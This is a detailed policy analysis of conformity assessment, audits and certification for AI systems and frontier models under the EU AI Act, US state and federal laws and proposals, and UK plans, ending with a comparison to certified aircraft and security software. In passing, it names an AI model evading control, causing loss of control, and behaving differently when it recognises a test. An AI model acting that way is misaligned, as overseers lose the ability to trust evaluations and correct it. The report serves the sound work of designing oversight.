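1. The law sets an essential requirement in general terms, for instance that a toy for small children must not have parts that could choke them.
2. European standards bodies write a technical standard at the European Commission's request. The one for toys uses a test cylinder about the size of a small child's throat, and a loose part that fits inside it fails.
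3. The Commission checks this harmonised standard and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A toymaker that follows it then gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the toy meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.
4. The toymaker assesses the toy. If it has not followed the standard, it also needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work.
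5. The toymaker signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the toy, and attaches the CE mark.
6. National authorities check toys already on sale and can order a recall. This is called market surveillance.

The CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement that a product meets EU requirements, even when a notified body has examined the product, though many buyers mistake the mark for an inspector's approval.

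For high-risk AI systems, the European Commission takes the essential requirements from Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. These articles cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. *Article 43*, as reproduced by the European Commission, gives providers different conformity assessment routes depending on what the system is for.

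| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications"; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
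| AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever that law requires, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators postponed the duties because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are fixed, so they would not change if the standards were delayed again. A system already on sale when the duties begin to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to launch early.

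A provider that assesses its own system follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the essential requirements. It also confirms that its development process matches the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to review these checks before the system goes on sale.

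Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation instead of the provider doing so. It can demand further tests and, if other ways of checking conformity are insufficient, access to the trained model and its parameters. Apollo has no such right at OpenAI, and its access depends on its contract with the company. Among the sensitive uses, only biometrics can require a notified body. The Commission may extend the requirement to the others after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

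The provider can normally choose any notified body, which creates the same incentive to find a lenient one as in voluntary audits. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains an exception. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the provider pays. This comes close to a model in which a developer pays for an assessor it did not choose. However, the exception will apply to little besides biometrics, because it excludes AI in regulated products and the other sensitive uses need no outside assessment.

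### The first harmonised standard

The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, sets out a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17.

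Like ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, EN 18286 covers a company's procedures rather than any particular product. A provider could follow it perfectly and still sell a face-recognition system that often identifies the wrong person. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything," which is an overstatement.

Standards for risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other areas are meant to follow, and they matter more for the choice of conformity assessment route. If the Commission has neither cited standards for the essential requirements nor issued common specifications by December 2027, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. Outside assessment would then increase, at least while notified bodies had enough capacity.

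To speed up publication, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that an AI standard could skip its final vote if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from that consultation would have to wait for the next version. This is a reasonable trade-off for having standards at all, but a first version could give providers a presumption of conformity despite faults that commenters had already pointed out. The Commission's review before it cites the standard is the main chance to catch those faults.

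### Why a frontier model gets no CE mark

Article 43 applies only to high-risk AI systems. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

Suppose a company uses GPT-6 Astra to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and puts it on sale in 2028. The tool is a high-risk system, so the company must carry out internal control, sign a declaration and attach a CE mark. OpenAI must agree in writing to give the company the information and technical access it needs for this. The assessment covers the tool's use in recruitment and does not require anyone to check whether Astra could help someone attack a power station. The CE mark applies to the tool, and the company awards it itself, so it does not show that the EU has approved Astra.

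OpenAI's own duties come from other articles. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

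These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* notes that models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They involve no notified body or declaration of conformity, and the provider does not need approval before release.

Article 55 also does not specify how much risk is too much or which tests are good enough. Article 56 leaves such questions to codes of practice, which companies may choose to sign.

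### Acceptance criteria in the Code of Practice

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a signatory should meet Article 55. Their Safety and Security chapter lists four systemic risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
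- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people

For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The decision must include a safety margin in case the tests missed a capability or attackers find a way around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not continue to develop, sell or use the model until it has reduced the risk.

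On paper, the Code's rule is firmer than Anthropic's current policy because it makes no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. But the signatory decides which risks count as "acceptable". It may also express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate", which is hardly easier to test than Anthropic's "very low". A company that wanted to keep going could comply by setting a lenient criterion, and the main obstacle would be having to justify that criterion in writing.

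### The Model Report compared with a safety case

The signatory puts that justification in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office. The report has most of the parts of a safety case.

| Part of a safety case | What the Model Report must contain | Main weakness or strength |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | That the model's systemic risks are acceptable | The provider defines "acceptable" |
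| Scope | The versions on sale or in use, and how people are expected to use them | Differences in risk between versions must be described |
| Argument | A detailed justification of the claim | No required structure connects each step to its evidence |
| Evidence | All relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test | The AI Office can look at raw answers and ask for more |
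| Defeaters | Foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail, and the limits of the safeguards | Nobody has to write an opposing case |
| Confidence | Safety margins, assumptions and uncertainties | No separate judgement of how strong the argument is |
| Residual risk | Risk estimates, comparing the model with safeguards against the model at its full ability | Words are enough |
| Review and decision | How the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced it | The AI Office receives the report but does not approve it |

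The evidence requirements are better than those of many published safety cases. Five samples are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they can show that a test was badly designed or that the scoring was too lenient. The conditions for failure are also useful because the provider must state in advance what would change its mind.

The argument is the weakest part because, as with a system card, a reader might have to work out which results support which claims. A provider is free to submit a proper safety case as its justification, and the AI Office should encourage this. A safety case would make gaps easier to find, which may discourage providers from submitting one voluntarily.

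Timing is the other problem. The AI Office must receive the report by the day the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days later. The provider must then send an interim version with the justification, but most of the evidence could reach the AI Office when millions of people are already using the model.

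A signatory has to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out commercially sensitive information.

### When outsiders must test the model

Before release, both the signatory's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must evaluate the model. The outside evaluators must be financially independent of the signatory, which must not control their conclusions. Under the Code, they get access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations. That is about half the length of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, so the signatory would have to start early to include a comparable study of beginners.

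The first of two exceptions applies if the company looks for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find any who are qualified. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so this could happen even if the company searches in good faith. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it decides how large that allowance should be.

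The other exception covers a "similarly safe or safer" model, which must score no more than negligibly higher than an earlier reference model on the relevant benchmarks and must not pose any materially different risk. This sensibly spares a company from commissioning a new evaluation for every small model. However, the company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, and a model that has been through the company's own full assessment can become the next reference. Small increases in capability and risk could therefore add up to large ones over successive models without an outsider testing any of those models.

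The Code also requires companies to give some outside evaluators free access after release, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Transluce would benefit from a rule like this for the internal models it is examining at OpenAI, but the Code's rule covers only models on the market.

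All of this is testing, and the Code does not require an outsider to review the argument in the Model Report. It calls for outside checks of the company's risk procedures only "as appropriate". A company that has METR repeat its cyber tests and reports the results could therefore still be the only judge of whether they justify release.

The Code is meant to separate the people in a company who check from those who build. One accepted arrangement assigns risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that this part of the Code needs clarification and offers a detailed checklist, though the executive would still work for the company.

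### How OpenAI applies the Code

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The document is a public summary of the framework OpenAI uses to comply with the Code, so the AI Office may receive a more detailed version.

OpenAI's framework sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and does not deploy a model if that risk is above an acceptable level. Severe harm includes an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. OpenAI doesn't specify how unlikely such an incident must be for the risk to be acceptable, whereas Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed a frequency limit for industrial sites.

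The highest cyber tier, Tier 3, is very close to the Critical threshold that OpenAI said Astra met in September. If Astra is at Tier 3, the May framework has no higher cyber tier, although the Code requires at least one that the model has not reached. Unless OpenAI has since added a fourth tier, it has no defined point at which a stronger successor would need stronger safeguards.

OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which seems to fall short of the Code's wording, even if the Code requires something nobody yet knows how to do well. Manipulation is one of the four risks the Code lists, and the Code allows criteria other than tiers only for unlisted risks. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable, because an influence campaign's success depends on how many people see it and whether they believe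 it, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. Under the Code, signatories will use such evaluators unless an exception applies. OpenAI often commissions outside tests, as it did for Astra, so its practice may be better than its wording. But the framework does not commit it to doing so for the next model.

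### What a signature is worth

Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Following a harmonised standard has more legal force because it gives a presumption of conformity. The Act also allows for harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but EN 18286 is not one of them.

Signing the Code still has some value. A signatory has a detailed method to follow and knows what the AI Office will ask for, whereas a company that refuses must show that its own method is adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that companies may take the second route. Under Article 101, the Commission must also consider commitments made in a code when it sets the size of a fine. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate, but this would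 not assess the companies that signed it.

If OpenAI and the AI Office disagreed about the missing tiers, the Commission could use its enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

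The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model, which gives its evaluators much more leverage than Apollo or Transluce has. But its role is closer to market surveillance than to certification, because it has no duty to evaluate every model and issues no certificate when an evaluation finds nothing wrong. The powers are only a few months old, so the EU's courts have had little time to consider how much systemic risk a provider may accept. For now, providers must rely on their own reading of "acceptable" and on what the AI Office tells them.

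## Audit laws and certification schemes in the United States and the United Kingdom

American lawmakers define acceptable risk no more precisely than the EU does, but Illinois will soon require a yearly outside audit of each large frontier developer, which the EU does not require. California and New York mainly require disclosure. A bill in Congress would go further than all three states by having licensed assessors judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. No one would certify that a model is safe under any of these laws and proposals, or under the voluntary schemes that companies and governments have set up alongside them.

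| Instrument and status | Who must act | What someone checks, and against what | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Publication of a safety framework and reports | No outside auditor | Fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the Act and with the developer's own framework | An auditor the developer hires | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
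| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (before the governor in September 2026) | Organisations that assess or audit AI | The assessors' own qualifications and independence | The state | Designation or registration |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | An auditor the developer hires | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment (bill) | Very large frontier developers | Whether safeguards are adequate, given the model's benefits | A licensed organisation the developer hires | The same fines, and possibly an emergency order |
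| White House accord (signed September 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | Whether internal controls work as intended | An auditor the company chooses | None in the accord |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Probably its members | Compliance with standards it has yet to write | Auditors it certifies | Undecided |
| Federal pre-release testing (since June 2026) | Developers of the most capable models, officially by choice | The model, against no published standard | The federal government | Possible limits on release |
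| UK assurance roadmap (2025) | Nobody | The competence and ethics of assessors | A professional scheme, eventually | None |

### What the states require

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A company that ignores its own framework breaks the law, but neither state requires an auditor to check compliance. Officials would have to learn of a breach from an incident, an employee or the company's own publications. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that neither law has an audit requirement like the one Illinois has added.

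Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework covering ten topics. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

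Illinois lets developers set their own thresholds and decide which safeguards are enough. For example, if a developer's framework promised to withhold only models that could shut down a national power grid without help, the developer could release a slightly weaker model and still pass the audit on that point. The auditor can recommend better ways of complying with Section 10, but has no mandate to judge whether the framework protects people.

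The audit covers more than the framework, because Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company called a risk "very low" while its own staff had strong evidence to the contrary, the auditor could report a breach. The ban exempts statements that the company made reasonably and in good faith.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An attack on the power supply in which an amateur directs the model, which is the main example in the cyber safety case template, seems to meet none of these conditions. The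 federal bill closes most of this gap by adding help with a "cyber weapon".

Auditors must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer may require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict their notes. The Act does not mention access to staff, and an auditor who can't question the people who apply a policy may miss a lot. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result.

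The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but barely exist for frontier models. In a critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber and weapons capabilities. The Act does require each report to explain its methods and list the auditors' conflicts of interest.

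Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for the report, they are entitled only to a redacted version. This is odd, because another part of the Act already protects any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests.

A bad audit carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general has to sue, and can recover at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The published report may be a stronger deterrent than the fine, since customers and insurers will read it.

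California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern AI assessors instead of developers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI describes SB 813 as a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would set rules on registration, independence and transparency for AI auditors. OpenAI supported both bills, which the legislature had passed and sent to Governor Gavin Newsom by 9 September. In ISO/IEC's terms, SB 813 resembles accreditation. It would help a developer find a competent assessor, but an assessor's place on the state's list would prove nothing about the models it had examined.

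### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require annual compliance audits, much like those in Illinois, for frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could not pass an audit with a framework that lacked substance.

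Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. It would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, and its reports would have to describe any material limit on that access. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the government at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to get a bad finding softened before the government sees it.

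Safeguards are adequate under the bill if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a weak test for a very useful model. For example, a hypothetical model with benefits worth $50 billion a year and a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass easily, because its expected loss is $10 billion a year. Its risk would be ten times the 0.1 per cent limit that Clymer and colleagues used as an illustration, assuming that limit covers one year.

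A favourable IVO report would come closer to certification, as ISO/IEC defines it, than anything in the state laws, because an independent body would state that a company had met a legal requirement. But the lead assessor would personally certify only that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest. A company that advertised such a report as proof of safety would be overstating what it shows.

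An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Violating either order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day. Illinois officials have no comparable power to suspend a model.

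The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations in the same areas, which is a real drawback. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. The compliance audits would begin a year after enactment, but the assessments of adequacy would start only a year after the government licensed an IVO with capacity to take on work. If licensing went slowly, the largest developers would face little more than the Illinois audit in the meantime.

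The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI backed it in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it to a committee with a new chair.

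In October, Anthropic pitched its own draft AI safety bill to US lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and only a federal judge could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Registration alone is a lower bar than a licence, which the government can refuse.

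Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, also from October, would come closest to certification before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before releasing a model. Cantwell may chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, but her framework is only an outline and depends on standards that nobody has written.

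### Pledges and a planned self-regulator

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
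3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

This structure is sensible for a company that wants to know whether its controls work. It is much less useful to outsiders, because the accord sets no standards for tests or auditors and does not require anyone to publish the results. The accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding", but it does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

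Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking the pledge, since it is a public promise. This would be easiest if the company hired no auditor and much harder if it hired one but showed the auditor very little, because the pledge does not specify how much an auditor must see.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a body that could supply some of the missing standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the work on 15 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority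 for Frontier AI.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned industry body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It is not yet clear how the body would enforce its standards. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

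Without that oversight, the comparison with FINRA is weak. American law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. A frontier developer could leave the new authority or never join. The three founders would also help decide who is qualified to audit them. Such a body could still do valuable work on shared test methods and incident reports, where the companies know the most, but it would be better for someone else to choose the auditors.

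### Federal testing without a published standard

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary federal programme for testing frontier models. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the programme is in practice a compulsory licensing scheme. The administration had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

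Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The administration was reportedly working on a standard, but might keep it secret because the testing programme is classified. Ball also doubted that the administration had the staff to write a good one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body with the relevant expertise, had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

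Such control can be clumsy. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. With a published standard, Anthropic could have shown that it complied, or outsiders could have seen that it did not.

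Ball predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release of a model as capable as Mythos until it had a standard. This now looks too pessimistic, since Fable 5 came back within three weeks and OpenAI began releasing the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September. Although the government has the strongest powers of any assessor in the table, its approval is the least informative, because a customer cannot infer from either release that the model met any particular requirement.

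Ball does not oppose federal action and considers the dangers serious. He thinks developers need clear rules because they recoup much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, and because safeguards improve as the public uses them. The second argument supports a gradual release more than an immediate one, since a faulty safeguard does less damage while few people can exploit it.

### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating objection

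The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act resemble an idea that Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023. The non-profit Fathom has since developed it. Under this proposal, the government sets outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. In Fathom's version, developers can choose whether to take part, and those that an IVO certifies get partial protection from lawsuits. An IVO can lose its licence if it certifies companies that don't achieve the outcomes.

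The case for this division of labour is that elected officials have the authority to set limits on danger but lack the expertise to measure it, while specialist firms have that expertise but no authority to set the limits. Several IVOs could also try different methods at once and replace them faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, hopes the arrangement would also "insulate the facts" about a model from politics.

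Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, objects that credit-rating agencies worked much as independent verification organizations (IVOs) would. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor that would. The agencies had government recognition, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival, while strict ratings would have lost them business immediately. Scholl expects IVOs to enforce the legal minimum and compete on speed and price.

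He also argues that customers may not push for strict audits. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code because they could lose it in a fire. But someone buying an AI model would suffer only a small part of the harm if another person used the same model for a cyberattack, and may prefer a lenient IVO that approves new features quickly.

The objection is convincing against Fathom's version, in which the developer chooses and pays its IVO. It is less convincing against licensed verification in general, because a law can change who chooses the IVO and how soon a lenient IVO faces consequences for its mistakes.

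A public body could assign an IVO to each developer, perhaps at random, as in the payment model described earlier. Scholl replies that random assignment destroys the competition meant to improve the methods. IVOs would no longer compete to be chosen by developers, but they could still compete for assignments if the public body gave more of them to IVOs whose past assessments held up best. This would require several competent IVOs, which may take years to appear.

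Courts could hold a negligent IVO liable for the harm it failed to prevent. This would help with ordinary losses, but a firm with $50 million in assets cannot pay for a $1 billion catastrophe, and its owners might reasonably bet that one will not happen. Protecting certified developers from lawsuits makes the problem worse unless the protection has limits. A developer should lose that protection if it misled its IVO or ignored a recommended fix.

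In a re-audit, a second team could repeat some of the assessments and compare the results. This would expose a lenient IVO before anyone got hurt. Suppose, with invented figures, that leniency keeps a client worth $20 million a year and that losing its licence would cost the IVO $300 million. If only a catastrophe would expose the leniency, and the yearly chance of one is 1 in 1,000, the IVO's expected loss is $300,000 a year, far less than the client is worth. If the second team repeats one assessment in five and catches a lenient one half the time, the yearly chance of losing the licence rises to 10 per cent and the expected loss to $30 million, which is more than the client is worth.

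Re-audit therefore looks like the most important of the three measures. Assignment removes the reward for leniency but does not reveal a careless IVO, and liability comes too late.

The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This is a good rule because it gives the IVO a strong reason to put the faults it finds in writing. Congress's auditors would also report every year on how independent IVOs are from the industry.

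But each developer would still choose its IVO, and the summary includes no routine re-audits, so a lenient assessment might be discovered only after an incident. Congress could fix both problems by letting the new under secretary of commerce assign the IVOs and pay for re-audits from a levy on the largest developers.

### The United Kingdom's assurance roadmap

The British government has focused on developing good AI assessors and has not yet required anyone to hire one. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which covers AI generally, not just frontier models. It considers certifying the people who carry out assessments, certifying their methods, and accrediting the firms they work for. The department favoured certifying people first because the technical standards needed for the other options are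 still immature.

The first step is a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics. Work on the skills assessors need and the information developers should give them is meant to prepare for a professional certification or registration scheme. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and planned to open it to applicants in spring 2026.

Starting with the profession is reasonable. Illinois will require audits in 2028 by auditors with "demonstrated competence", but its law does not set up a scheme for deciding who has it. However, a professional certificate would certify the assessor, not the model. The roadmap also gives assessors no right to enter a company, so even an excellent British assessor would need the developer's invitation.

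AISI is the main British assessor of frontier models. It tests them by agreement with the companies and publishes some of its findings. It does not issue certificates, and it has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a company from releasing one.

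## How certifying a frontier model differs from certifying software

AISI does not certify models, but other bodies have certified software for decades, including flight-control software for aircraft. Their methods assume that engineers wrote down what the software should do and that the software will stay the same after the assessment, but neither assumption holds for a frontier model.

### Three ways to certify software

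DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, sorts software into five levels by the effect a failure could have, from Level A (could bring down the aircraft) to Level E (no effect on safety). A developer has to meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. Engineers write the requirements, refine them until programmers can code from them, and record which code and tests belong to each one. The developer has to explain or remove any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

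Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercise. Suppose the spoilers on a wing may deploy only if the wheels are on the ground, the throttle is idle and the pilot has armed the system. Trying every combination of these conditions takes eight tests. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough to show this here. One has every condition met, and each of the other three has a different condition missing. With twenty such conditions, MC/DC would take 21 tests, while trying every combination would take more than a million.

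Aircraft software gets no certificate of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings.

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products, the developer writes a security target that lists the threats, the assumptions about the setting and the product's protections. A licensed laboratory examines one version of the product in one configuration, and a national body issues the certificate. The seven evaluation levels, EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but its security target assumed a well-managed community of users who were not hostile,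 so the certificate did not cover systems exposed to determined attackers.

IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in industry, bases the reliability a system needs on the risk it must reduce. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would become dangerous once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate an explosion at most once in 5,000 years. An automatic shut-off may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. This puts it at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 on a scale of 1 to 4, which covers failure rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000. Higher levels call for stricter development methods, because engineers cannot measure software's failure rate as they would a valve's. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

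### Seven points of comparison

| Point | Conventional certified software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers write down what the software must do before they build it | The developer sets general principles and discovers many abilities after training |
| Traceability | Each requirement links to particular code and tests | Nobody can point to the weights that carry out a given rule |
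| Coverage | Tools show which code the tests missed | No comparable tool shows which behaviour the tests missed |
| Repeatability | The same input usually gives the same output | Answers vary between runs and with small changes in wording |
| Boundary | One version in one configuration | Weights, instructions, filters and tools, each of which can change separately |
| Range of uses | A known function, often with trained operators | Almost any task, for anyone with an account |
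| Behaviour under test | Normally the same as in use | Possibly different if the model recognises the test |

Coverage is probably the hardest of these to replace. When the tests for an aircraft's software miss a line of code, engineers know that a test or a requirement may be missing. An assessor could record which of a model's artificial neurons a test activates, but individual neurons don't correspond to requirements, so the assessor would learn little from an inactive one. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about what was measured, such as that MC/DC testing found no errors, from the useful claim that the program has no unreachable code. A theory of the test method links the two. For a model, the nearest equivalent to that theory is the statistical rule for test runs without failures, which does not hold when attackers choose the prompts.

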